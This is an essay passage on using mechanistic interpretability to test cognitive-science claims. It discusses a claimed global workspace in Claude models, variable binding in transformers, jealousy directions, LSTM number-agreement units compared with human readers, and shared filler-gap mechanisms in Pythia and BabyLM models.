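The long argument over targets and settings supports Sullivan's view in one respect, because it was mostly about the link to the brain, and the modellers could inspect their networks at any time. But some of the best evidence against that link came from working out what the units do, which the resemblance between the lattices had hidden.

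### Working in both directions

*Explaining Brain Computation Through Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* proposes two routes for making such comparisons systematic. In the Mechanism-to-Brain route, researchers extract a mechanism from a network and treat it as a hypothesis about neurons. In the Brain-to-Mechanism route, they start from a known match between a network and the brain, then use interpretability to find the network components that might carry out the same computation. Each route is meant to constrain the other, and a mismatch should lead researchers to revise the analysis of the network, the hypothesis about the brain, or both.

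We can try both routes on grid cells. With the first route, we would treat the band-like units as a hypothesis about the brain and predict that an animal could still path-integrate if its grid cells were disrupted. The experiment on mice counts against this prediction, although deleting a receptor is less precise than removing units from a network. With the second, we would start from the close match between the networks and recordings from mice. If that match only reflects how varied the networks' activity is, there may be no shared computation to find. So researchers would first have to check whether untrained networks, or networks with a different mechanism, match the recordings equally well.

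The proposal describes deep networks as "computational model organisms", which revives McCloskey's comparison with laboratory animals, and Green's objection about shared ancestry still applies. The proposal is a framework, and whether it can deliver causal explanations of cognition depends on results from brains. A convincing case would be a mechanism found in a trained network that correctly predicted the effect of an intervention on the brain when rival mechanisms predicted something else. For grid cells, continuous attractor models have come closest to this. They predicted that the relations between grid cells would stay the same across environments and behavioural states, and later recordings confirmed it, but researchers designed those models by hand rather than finding them in a trained network.

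## Cognitive terms for what is found inside networks

In the dispute about grid cells, researchers shared a score for how hexagonal a cell's firing pattern is, which anyone can also apply to a unit in a network. Researchers now report finding a workspace, symbols and emotions inside language models, but they have no agreed score for any of these. Such a report might be a discovery about workspaces or emotions, or it might only extend the word to something new. Engineers extended the word "attention" in this way when they used it to name a mechanism in transformers. The mechanism is very useful, but its existence is not evidence about how people attend.

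### Three conditions

A report of this kind is a discovery about the construct if it meets three conditions:

- **The definition comes from outside the network.** If "workspace" means whatever set of activations the researchers found, then the claim to have found one is true by definition. The definition should also fit the human cases that gave the word its meaning.
- **The test could have failed.** Someone who looks through enough activations will find some that resemble a familiar mental state, much as a flexible enough map will find an algorithm in a network with random weights. A result supports the label only if a network without the construct, or another part of the same network, would probably have given a different result.
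- **The finding bears on a dispute about the construct.** A botanist who correctly identifies an oak has learned something about that tree, but nothing about oaks. To learn about the construct, we need a result that changes the odds on something its students disagree about, such as whether one of its features can exist without another.

A report that meets only the first two conditions still describes a discovery about the network and names it accurately, so the third condition is not as strict as it may seem. A report that fails either of the first two is using the cognitive term in a new sense.

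### Global workspace theory

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic argue that the company's Claude language models have something like the global workspace that some neuroscientists attribute to people.

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. On this theory, the brain contains many specialised processors, for functions such as vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. Most of what they do is unconscious. Information becomes conscious when the brain selects it and broadcasts it to all the processors, so that the person can talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

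Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop a version of the theory in which broadcasting depends on neurons with long connections across the brain. They summarise the evidence in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of replies that Anthropic invited. One signature of conscious access is ignition, in which brain activity suddenly jumps, spreads and sustains itself about a quarter of a second after a stimulus that a person notices. An unnoticed stimulus causes a small wave that dies out. A stimulus exactly at the threshold causes ignition on some trials and the small wave on the others. Another signature is limited capacity, which explains why people concentrating on one thing can fail to see someone in a gorilla suit.

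"Conscious" here means available for reasoning, speech and action, which philosophers call access consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on phenomenal consciousness, that is, on whether being in such a state feels like anything.

### What the researchers measured and changed

Gurnee and colleagues started from five properties that researchers commonly attribute to consciously accessible information. People can report it, summon it deliberately, reason with it and put it to many uses, and it is a small part of what the brain processes. They searched the model for activations with the first property, reportability, then tested those activations for the other four.

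Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a small change to a layer's activations would change the activations in the final layer, at the same word or later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂(final-layer activations) / ∂(this layer's activations)

The model already has a fixed table of weights, W, that turns final-layer activations into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word). Apart from a rescaling step, the lens applies the same table earlier:

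token scores = W J h

Here h is the activation vector at the earlier layer. Each token thus gets its own direction in that layer, and moving the activation along it makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later. The J-space consists of the activation vectors that combine a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

The researchers can read the J-space by listing the highest-scoring tokens, and alter it by swapping two of them. If an activation vector contains 0.9 of the "spider" direction and 0.1 of the "ant" direction, a swap changes these to 0.1 and 0.9 and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" names neither animal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed it with 8, and after this kind of swap it answered 6.

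### Which of the tests could have failed

The lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output, so they would be expected to have some connection to report. *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, objects that the J-space is an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness. The objection is largely right about report, and Gurnee and colleagues say they expected some relationship between the J-space and report by construction.

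They had no such guarantee for the other properties. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". A concept was most prominent when the model was told to think about it, less prominent when it was told to ignore it, and least prominent when the concept wasn't mentioned. People also have trouble suppressing a thought when told not to think of a white bear.

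A stricter test of reasoning used representations that the researchers had found without the lens. They averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied the same concept, such as China, in different ways. Only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in such an average lay in the J-space. Swapping that part for its counterpart from another concept changed the answer to match the new concept on 61 per cent of 90 prompts, compared with 28 per cent for swapping the remainder. Swapping the remainder while holding the relevant J-space directions fixed lowered its rate to 6 per cent. If the J-space had only recorded what the model was about to say, swapping the remainder should have had more effect than swapping the J-space part.

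The most distinctive prediction is that routine processing should bypass the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model also broke lines of text at about the right width with no number visible in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65.

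These results could easily have gone the other way, but the word "automatic" risks making the argument circular. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define an automatic task, for a language model, as one that doesn't need the J-space. Automatic tasks would then bypass the J-space by definition, so their doing so would not be a finding. The researchers count recalling a single fact as automatic, but removing the ten most active J-space directions badly damaged the model's answers to trivia questions, some of which may take more than one step. They also admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. A better test would sort the tasks beforehand by a human criterion, such as whether people can do them while distracted.

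### Signatures present and missing

The theory is also about how a workspace is organised. The closest results in the model are as follows.

| Feature of the human workspace | Closest result in the model |
|---|---|
| Limited capacity | About 25 directions active at once, with less than 10 per cent of the variation in activations |
| Broadcast to many processors | The next layer amplifies J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones |
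| Ignition | From about 38 per cent of the way through the layers, a blend of two inputs resolves into one or the other |
| Separate specialised processors | No evidence |
| Recurrent loops that sustain the content | None while the model computes a single token |

The J-space's capacity depends on what we count. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any point, and one or two in any layer. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list of 80 was present after the model had read the first few, including animals it had not yet reached. Dehaene and Naccache put human working memory at three or four items and suggest that the 25 directions often describe facets of a single idea.

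Broadcast worked less reliably than the table implies. If "France" is available to every process that needs it, a single swap of "France" for "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. It did in that example, but across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised that to 101.

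To test for ignition, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and put the blend after phrases such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers the activations reflected the proportions. In later layers they were close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold. This resembles ignition, but the switch also appeared in the activations as a whole, so it isn't specific to the J-space. The switch also involves a choice between two readings of one word, whereas in the brain different contents compete to enter a limited workspace.

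### What workspace theorists and others replied

Dehaene and Naccache call the work a landmark because it offers a mechanistic, testable version of their theory. They are most interested in the fact that the J-space emerged from training without anyone designing it. They think brains and machines may both arrive at a workspace because it is a good solution to the problem of flexible thought. They also proposed tests from research on people, and one led to some of the best evidence. The model read a passage that implied a country, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, and had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when it had to name a different country. In people, holding back an obvious answer is a standard sign of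 conscious control.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, separate three claims that the word "workspace" can run together:

1. Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
2. These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effect it has.
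3. The stream is a workspace in the full sense, which connects specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them.

Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. They point out that the lens picks out directions with large effects on later processing, so these directions might be influential for different reasons and have little else in common. They don't object to the term "global workspace", but note that the paper offers no evidence of modules.

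Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study, expected something like the J-space for reasons unrelated to consciousness. A model that reasons in several steps before producing a word has to store the intermediate results somewhere, and if many circuits use the same concept, storing that concept in one format is efficient. Nanda repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6, an openly available model. The tests with several languages worked, but those with poetry and arithmetic did not, possibly because of his errors or the model's weaker abilities. In questions that needed two facts, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so these tests gave no clear evidence that the intermediate step mattered.

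Nanda's argument weakens the case for the label, because a shared store for intermediate results would also produce many of the effects that Gurnee and colleagues observed. Such a store explains less well why telling the model to think about something works, a result that surprised Nanda.

The report therefore meets the first condition for the term "access consciousness", which Ned Block and others defined long before language models existed. It doesn't meet it for "global workspace" in the traditional sense, since two of the theory's defining features are missing. It partly meets the second condition, since several of the tests could have failed.

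Within a single pass, the model has no recurrent loops or dedicated neurons, yet it shows much of the split between accessible and automatic information, so neither seems strictly necessary for that split. Dehaene and Naccache reply that the brain may have evolved special neurons because of its own physical limits. They also suggest checking whether the prefrontal cortex, like the model, stores conscious and unconscious contents as overlapping patterns in the same cells. This hypothesis came partly from looking inside a network, and brain recordings could refute it.

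The finding does little to settle whether Dehaene and Naccache are right that access is all there is to consciousness. Someone who is sure that Claude feels nothing can take the same result to refute their theory, and Bayne (2026) reports that most experts remain sceptical of consciousness in language models. Removing J-space directions made the model describe its own "experience" in flatter, more mechanical language, but it had the same effect when the model described a person waiting by the phone for bad news. This is better evidence of how the model writes about experience than of whether it has any.

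### Symbols in the problem or in the mechanism

Cognitive scientists have argued about symbols for much longer. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out in 1988 that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A system that combines symbols by rules has this ability automatically. They thought neural networks lacked it, and concluded that networks could model the mind only if they implemented a symbolic system.

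In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that the behaviour no longer supports this conclusion:

1. The main evidence for symbols in the mind is that people combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce an open-ended range of new sentences and learn rules from few examples.
2. Modern networks do these things too, when we judge them by the standards we apply to people. About 67 per cent of the sentences that the language model GPT-2 produced had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared.
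3. So the behaviour doesn't show that the processes in human minds are symbolic.
4. But the networks learned from language and computer code, which symbolic systems generated. Symbols therefore still describe the problem that people and networks have to solve.

In Marr's terms, they assign symbols to the computational level and networks to the algorithmic level. Human mistakes give this proposal some support. People, like language models, judge logical arguments partly by what they already know about the world, and networks trained on many small learning tasks match people's departures from the rules better than purely symbolic models do. The second step is the weakest, because misspellings or a change of tone can still make a language model respond unsafely to a dangerous request, and these models still need far more text than a child hears.

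The argument is about behaviour and leaves open what happens inside the networks. Yang and colleagues (2025) reported that a large language model completes abstract patterns in three stages. For example, the model might be given "cup dog cup, pen sky pen, hat box" and have to supply "hat". Attention heads in early layers replace each word with a variable based on the word's relation to the others, so "cup", "pen" and "hat" all become A. Heads in the middle layers predict that the next variable is A. Later heads retrieve the word that A stands for in the current case, which is "hat".

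This report meets the conditions well. For cognitive scientists, a variable is a role that stays the same whatever fills it, and that definition does not depend on transformers. We can test for a variable by patching in activations from a prompt in which the same word plays a different role and seeing whether the answer follows the role or the word. The result also bears on the dispute, because it suggests that symbols may describe part of the mechanism too, at least for this task in this model.

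Internal evidence can therefore help decide between the two accounts of a network, if we first agree on what counts as implementing a symbolic system. Griffiths and colleagues call for work on this question and expect real networks to fall somewhere between implementing symbols and doing without them. One reasonable criterion is that the variables work equally well with common words, rare words and invented strings. If performance declines steadily as words become less familiar, the mechanism only approximates a symbolic one.

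The same evidence can't decide between the two accounts of people. If every language model turned out to use variables, we would know that training on human language tends to produce them, but children might learn in another way. Even if no model used variables, people still might. People's mistakes in logical arguments don't decide between the accounts either, since they could come from an approximate mechanism or from a symbolic one that competes with ordinary beliefs.

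### Jealousy and the day of the week

Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, defined their term with unusual care. They studied social-comparison jealousy, which psychologists define as a response to being outdone by someone else. They took two main causes from the psychological literature, the other person's superiority and how much the area of competition matters to one's sense of self. This account was not written to fit a network, so the study clearly meets the first condition.

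For each factor, they used 200 pairs of short stories meant to differ only in that factor, and took the difference in activations as the factor's direction. They then removed the overlap between the directions, estimated how much each contributed to jealousy, and pushed the activations along each direction to see whether the models' judgements changed. As a control, they included a factor that should not matter: whether the story took place on a Tuesday or a Thursday. Across eight models from three families, they report that jealousy is a weighted combination of the two causes, with superiority as the trigger and relevance as a multiplier.

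The control makes it possible for the test to fail, but the test is still easy to pass, because almost anything in a story about rivals matters more to jealousy than the day of the week. A harder control would be a factor that affects a related emotion, such as a failure that disappoints the character when no rival is present. This would also help distinguish two interpretations of the result. If the causes add up, relevance should increase jealousy even without a rival, but if relevance multiplies the effect of a rival, it should make no difference until one appears.

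The study does worse on the third condition. The models judged how jealous a character would be, and they had learned from text by people who already know what makes others jealous. Finding the two causes inside the models therefore shows how they organise this knowledge, but adds little evidence about what causes jealousy in people. Psychologists have proposed two further factors, how similar the rival is and whether the jealous person has something else to be proud of. Shou and Guan set these aside in advance as secondary, on theoretical grounds, so their results cannot show whether these factors are secondary even for the models.

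## Predictions about human language drawn from inside language models

Shou and Guan found two causes of jealousy inside language models, but psychologists had already proposed both. A result from inside a network is a beyond-model discovery only if we learn something about people from it. Four questions help to decide whether we do:

1. Is the claim about people new, or did existing theories already make it?
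2. Did it come from looking inside the network, or would the network's behaviour have suggested it just as well?
3. Could an experiment on people show that it is wrong?
4. Has anyone done such an experiment, and did the claim survive?

A discovery needs a good answer to all four questions. Saxe and colleagues had no answer to the fourth when they published the equation they had derived for brain activity and behaviour. Two lines of research on grammar have also produced claims of this sort. Researchers have tested people on the predictions about how verbs agree with their subjects, but so far they have tested the predictions about questions and related sentences only on models.

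### Two units out of 1,300

In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb is plural because "boys" is plural, although the nearest noun, "car", is singular. A system that predicts the verb has to store the fact that "boys" is plural while it processes "near the car". People sometimes mistakenly make the verb agree with the nearer noun.

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) investigated how one network chooses the correct form of a verb. The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network like Elman's in which each unit has gates that control what it stores. It had two hidden layers of 650 units and had learned to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. The researchers counted its answer as correct if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

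They then set the activation of each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time. Disabling one unit lowered accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet" from 92.0 to 48.0 per cent, about the same as guessing. Disabling another lowered accuracy on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" from 87.2 to 54.2 per cent. No other unit had a comparable effect. The first unit mattered only for plural subjects and the second only for singular ones, so they became known as the plural unit and the singular unit.

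The gates explain how a single unit can remember something across several words. At each word, a unit updates its stored value by this rule:

new value = forget gate × old value + input gate × candidate value

Both gates lie between 0 and 1, and the candidate value depends on the current word and the network's previous state. With made-up numbers, the singular unit handles "the boy near the cars greets" roughly as follows:

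- At "boy", the forget gate is near 0 and the input gate near 1, so the unit discards its old value and stores a new one, say −0.9.
- During "near the cars", the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate near 0. The new value is 1 × −0.9 + 0 × (whatever "cars" would have written), which is still −0.9.
- Just before the verb, a third gate opens and lets the stored value affect the output. The unit's outgoing weights then favour "greets" over "greet".

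Some part of the network has to open and close the gates at the right words. In a separate search, Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that tracked sentence structure. The activity of one unit followed the phrase between the subject and its verb, and that unit had strong connections to the two number units.

Many other units also carried information about number, but only for the noun the network had read last. A probe trained on the network without its two number units could identify the subject's number for a few words, then gave the wrong answer once a noun of the other number appeared. This short-range information is enough for "the boy probably greets", which explains why disabling the number units did no harm in such sentences.

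### Why the inner verb should be harder

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, asked what happens when a sentence requires the network to remember two grammatical numbers at once. They compared the network to an animal model, citing McCloskey, and used it to generate hypotheses about people.

Consider "The boys that the farmer near the fathers watches know the daughters." The outer subject, "boys", goes with "know", and the inner subject, "farmer", goes with "watches". If the network works as described, it should process the sentence like this:

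1. At "boys", the long-range store records "plural". It then stays closed to new input until "know".
2. At "farmer", the short-range units switch to "singular", but the long-range store is already in use.
3. At "fathers", the short-range units switch back to "plural".
4. The inner verb is next. Nothing reliable remains of the fact that "farmer" was singular, and both sources of information favour the plural, so the network should wrongly predict "watch".
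5. At the outer verb, the long-range store still holds "plural", so the network should correctly predict "know".

Two similar sentences should cause much less trouble. If we leave out "near the fathers", the short-range units can still supply the number of "farmer". In "The boys say that the farmer near the fathers watches the daughters", the network has already used the number of "boys" for the verb "say" by the time it reaches "farmer", so the store is free again.

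The prediction is surprising because the outer verb is always further from its subject than the inner verb is from its own. If distance were the main source of difficulty, the outer verb would be harder.

### Twenty Italian networks

Before testing the prediction, Lakretz and colleagues checked whether other networks developed the same mechanism. They switched to Italian, partly because an available Italian network handled nested sentences better than the English one, and partly because English plural verbs look the same as infinitives, which makes plural forms unusually common. They used the existing Italian network, which had learned from about 80 million words of Wikipedia, and trained 19 more that differed only in their random starting weights.

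The mechanism was slightly less concentrated than in English, since disabling any single unit left accuracy above the level of guessing. For sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun in between, disabling the two most important units was enough on average to reduce accuracy to that level, and disabling three or fewer was enough in every network. Disabling more made the networks choose the singular in most cases, so singular seems to be their default. In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit opened and closed its gates as described above. Seven of these networks used a single unit for both singular and plural, with a positive value for one and a negative value for the other.

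The researchers found the same arrangement for grammatical gender. In Italian, an adjective such as "short" must match the gender of a subject several words earlier, and disabling three units lowered average accuracy to close to 50 per cent. So this mechanism is much more consistent than the algorithms for modular addition, which varied with small changes in design. But all 20 networks shared one design, and Lakretz and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of unit might lead to a different mechanism.

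### Sixty-one Italian readers

Lakretz and colleagues then tested the Italian network and 61 psychology students on four kinds of sentence:

| | Inner subject next to its verb | Inner subject separated from its verb |
|---|---|---|
| One after the other | The son says that the boy loves… | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows… |
| Nested | The son that the boy observes avoids… | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids… |

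Each student read 540 sentences over two sessions. The words appeared one at a time, two per second, and the student pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. A third of the sentences were correct, a third had one verb with the wrong number, and the rest were fillers, most of which contained other kinds of mistake. Students made an error when they missed a verb with the wrong number, and the network made an error when it gave the wrong verb form the higher probability.

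The researchers assumed that people also have a small store and made two predictions about them. When the two subjects differ in number, people should make more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. They should also make more errors on the inner verb when a phrase separates it from its subject. The main results below are for sentences in which the two subjects differed in number.

| | Network | People |
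|---|---|---|
| Sentences with one dependency after the other | Almost no errors | Few errors |
| Nested, outer verb | Fewer than 50% errors | Fewer errors than on the inner verb |
| Nested, inner verb next to its subject | Many errors, but fewer than 50% | More errors than on the outer verb |
| Nested, inner verb separated from its subject | More than 50% errors | Slightly fewer than 50% errors |
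| Did the separation make differing subjects more harmful? | Yes | No significant effect |

The first prediction succeeded, because in people, as in the network, a mismatch in number between the two subjects increased errors more on the inner verb than on the outer one. The second prediction failed. People made somewhat more errors when a phrase separated the inner subject from its verb, but the effect of mismatched subjects was not significantly larger in those sentences. People also did better than chance on the hardest sentences, though only just (p = 0.028), whereas the network usually chose the wrong form.

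These results support some parts of the hypothesis more than others. The second prediction came most directly from the size of the network's store, because the separating phrase removes the network's short-range backup. The first has other possible explanations. On one existing theory, readers who reach a verb that seems wrong search their memory for a matching subject and sometimes retrieve the wrong noun. Simulations based on this theory had already predicted that readers would take longer over inner verbs than outer ones. Lakretz and colleagues accept that such a theory would also predict more errors on inner verbs, although nobody had simulated the errors.

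The confirmed prediction does count against another theory, in which a noun's number can travel upwards through the sentence's tree structure and interfere with the subject. But in these nested sentences the interfering noun is the outer subject, which is higher in the tree than the inner one, so its number would have to travel downwards. The experiment therefore helps researchers choose between theories of human agreement, though it doesn't confirm the network's mechanism.

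Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference may be in how many long dependencies the network and people can track. Perhaps the network can track one and people can track two, in which case people should fail with three. This would be hard to test, because people can barely understand sentences with three levels of nesting, and almost any theory in which memory is limited predicts failure there.

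The four questions therefore have mixed answers. The prediction about the inner verb was partly new. Anyone could have found the network's difficulty by giving it the right sentences, but the researchers used its internal mechanism to work out which sentences to try and why the inner verb should be harder. The experiment could have contradicted both of their predictions, and it did contradict one. The study is a good example of using a network to find an informative experiment, but it gives little reason to think that people store grammatical number the way the network does.

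### Were the tests equal?

Andrew Lampinen objected in 2024 that people and models had been tested on these sentences under unequal conditions. The Italian students, for example, had 40 practice sentences at the start of each session, and after every sentence the computer told them whether they had answered correctly. The network had no practice or feedback, and it had to predict the verb before seeing it, whereas the students could look at the verb and decide whether it was wrong.

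These differences weaken the claim that people are better at nested sentences than the network. Counting errors only on sentences that contained a mistake also weakens it, because a student who answered "correct" whenever in doubt would have missed many mistakes. An error rate of 50 per cent therefore doesn't reliably indicate guessing. The comparison between inner and outer verbs is less affected, because the same students judged both under the same conditions.

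It was also unclear whether the failure was peculiar to LSTMs, which transformers have largely replaced. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, tested eight transformers, including four sizes of GPT-2. The English models did almost perfectly on the inner verb in sentences like "The keys that the man holds are…". But when the researchers added three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are…", the models did worse than chance on "holds", though still better than chance on "are". The two Italian models did poorly even on the easier nested sentences, probably because they had too little training.

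This looks like the LSTM's failure, but the explanation may be quite different. Attention lets a transformer consult earlier words directly, so it need not have the same small store. The GPT-2 models failed only when the inner subject was singular and the nouns around it were plural. If the outer subject were simply occupying a store, the reverse arrangement should have caused a similar failure. All these models also made more errors with singular subjects, so a preference for plural verbs probably contributed. Lakretz and colleagues did not look inside the transformers, and they leave the mechanism open.

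GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the models of 2026 are far larger and have had much more training, so we can't infer from this result whether they still fail on these sentences. A fair test would include practice sentences with the right answers in the model's prompt, much as the students had practice and feedback. Even if a current model then made no errors, the finding about people's inner and outer verbs would still hold, because it rests on the students' answers.

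### One mechanism for many constructions

In "I wonder what the lion ate", "what" stands for the thing eaten, but it comes near the start of the sentence instead of after the verb. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "ate" the gap. Many constructions have this pattern, including questions, relative clauses and clefts such as "It was the gazelle that the lion ate". In most linguistic theories, these constructions share an underlying structure.

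*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tested whether language models also treat these constructions alike. The study used pairs of nearly identical sentences from seven constructions, with a filler in only one sentence of each pair. The bracketed word or punctuation mark is what should come next.

| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler |
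|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked [.] | I know that the man liked [him] |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked [.] | I wonder if the man liked [him] |
| Direct question | Who did the man like [?] | Did the man like [him] |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked [was] | The boy and the man liked [him] |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked [.] | It was clear that the man liked [the boy] |
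| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked [was] | That the man liked [it] |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked [.] | Actually, the man liked [the boy] |

They used distributed alignment search to find a single direction in a model's activations that encoded the difference between the two columns. Suppose we find this direction using questions, then run the model on "It was clear that the man liked" and change its activations along that direction to match those from "I know who the man liked". If the model now predicts that the sentence will end, the direction found for fillers in questions also works in clefts.

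They measured the effect by adding two logarithms:

score = log(original continuation ÷ new continuation, before the swap) + log(new continuation ÷ original continuation, after the swap)

Each continuation here stands for its probability. If the model gives "him" a probability of 0.2 and a full stop 0.02, the first ratio is 0.2/0.02, or 10. If the swap changes these probabilities to 0.02 and 0.1, the second ratio is 0.1/0.02, or 5, and the score is log 10 + log 5, or about 3.9 with natural logarithms. A swap that changes neither probability scores 0.

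In the main test, on Pythia language models, Boguraev and colleagues trained the search on six constructions and tested it on the seventh. One control was subject-verb agreement, which requires the model to connect words about as far apart but involves no gap. The other control used verbs that do or don't take an object, so the expected continuations were again a full stop or "him". If the search had only found a direction for producing full stops, that direction should have worked on the second control too.

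Transfer to the missing construction was significantly stronger than transfer to either control, at every position in the simpler sentences and nearly every position in sentences with an extra clause. This is good evidence that the constructions share some internal structure in Pythia. The result is not new as a claim about people, because most linguists already thought that the constructions share structure in people, and experiments had found that adults process several of them in similar ways.

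### Frequency and animacy

Boguraev and colleagues think the variation in transfer could do more to change linguistic theory. For example, transfer varied with frequency: rarer constructions generally benefited more from directions learned on other constructions, and directions learned on common constructions transferred slightly better. They suggest that common constructions appear often enough in training for a model to develop robust mechanisms for them, which it then uses for similar but rarer constructions.

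The pattern had exceptions. Topicalization is rare but benefited little, and relative clauses were the most common construction but transferred poorly to others. The proposed explanation is that both differ grammatically from the rest. That may be right, but it was proposed after the results were known, and two exceptions are a lot among seven constructions. The frequency estimates also came from a separate collection of English sentences, not from Pythia's training text.

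The other influence was animacy, meaning whether the filler refers to a living thing. Transfer was weaker when the direction came from sentences with animate fillers and the test sentences had inanimate ones, or the other way round. This happened even within one construction, although on the usual linguistic accounts changing "who" to "what" doesn't change the structure of a question. Similarly, people tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just met, and this tendency, called priming, is stronger when some of the words are the same.

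Boguraev and colleagues say their findings don't show which of two interpretations is right. People may have a general rule for fillers and gaps, and the model may have learned an imperfect version that depends too much on particular words. Or the rule may also be less general in people than linguists have assumed. Only the second interpretation would require a change to linguistic theory, and evidence for it has to come from people.

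### The same question with another method

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, re-examined the seven constructions with activation patching, which involves no search that could overfit to a particular set of sentences. They used a much more varied vocabulary. As a control, they included sentences like "Paris is the capital of", which have no gap but require the model to connect two words about as far apart as those in the seven constructions.

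They also found a shared mechanism, and they located it more precisely. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, early layers process the filler. A few attention heads in the middle layers, three of them especially important, then carry the information to the verb, and later layers use it to predict what comes next. The same heads mattered in all seven constructions. Larger Pythia models and two of Google's Gemma models also had a shared mechanism, though models with more layers had it in earlier layers.

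To check the result, Kumon and Yanaka increased the activations of the three heads and tested the model on an existing set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The model preferred the grammatical sentence more often in most filler-gap cases where it had room to improve. It also improved noticeably on other kinds of sentence, including nested clauses and agreement between a verb and a distant subject, so these heads may help track sentence structure in general.

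They also studied "any" and "ever", which are acceptable only in certain contexts. A sentence can start with "No student has liked any", but "The student has liked any" sounds wrong. Conditionals, questions and superlatives also allow these words. The components that mattered differed between eight such contexts, and the researchers found no mechanism common to all of them. This makes the result for fillers more convincing, because the method doesn't find a shared mechanism everywhere. *Language models use monotonicity to assess NPI licensing*, a 2021 study of an LSTM, had argued for a single mechanism for words like "any", so the result may depend on the kind of network or the method used to study it.

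When Kumon and Yanaka used distributed alignment search on the same problem, it worked much worse on sentences with new vocabulary and a new template, whereas patching gave consistent results. The search seems to have partly learned features of its training sentences. They point out that the earlier test with a different animacy was not fully independent of the training data, because the two shared some expected continuations.

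Two methods now support the shared mechanism, but the animacy effect is in more doubt. A direction fitted to sentences with "who" might work badly with "what" because of the fitting, even if the model processes both in the same way. Researchers could test this by comparing the two kinds of filler using patching alone.

Frequency did affect the speed of learning in the patching experiments. Questions after "know" are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts. After 4,000 training steps, the pattern for these questions was close to its final form, while the pattern for pseudo-clefts was still developing at 10,000 steps. Both eventually came to use the shared mechanism. A corresponding but unsurprising prediction would be that children master rare constructions later than common ones.

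### A model with a child's supply of words

Pythia learned from far more language than any child hears, so a child's experience might not be enough to produce the same mechanism. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated part of the work on a small model from the BabyLM Challenge, trained on about 100 million words. The model's developers had saved copies of it during training, so Desai and Nair could see when the mechanism appeared. They compared direct questions, which are common in speech to children, with topicalization, which is almost absent from such speech.

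Using the same kind of score as before, they found almost no effect after a million words (0.8) and a weak one after 10 million (about 3). The effect became strong, by a threshold taken from work on Pythia, only after about 50 million. At 100 million words, the scores were:

| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

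The model had therefore learned something that the two constructions share, although each direction worked best on its own construction. Transfer was again stronger when animacy matched. This repeats the earlier finding in another model but uses the same method, so overfitting is still a concern.

Desai and Nair expected directions learned from questions, the more common construction, to transfer better to topicalization than the reverse. They found the opposite, but the difference disappeared in model copies with more training. So the idea that rare constructions borrow from common ones is not yet well established, even for models.

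Desai and Nair's main conclusion is that predicting the next word is not enough to learn constructions with fillers and gaps from a human amount of language, and that children need biases specific to language. English-speaking children show some sensitivity to fillers and gaps at about 18 months and understand them well between three and five. After ten million words, roughly the experience of a child between two and five, the model's mechanism was still weak.

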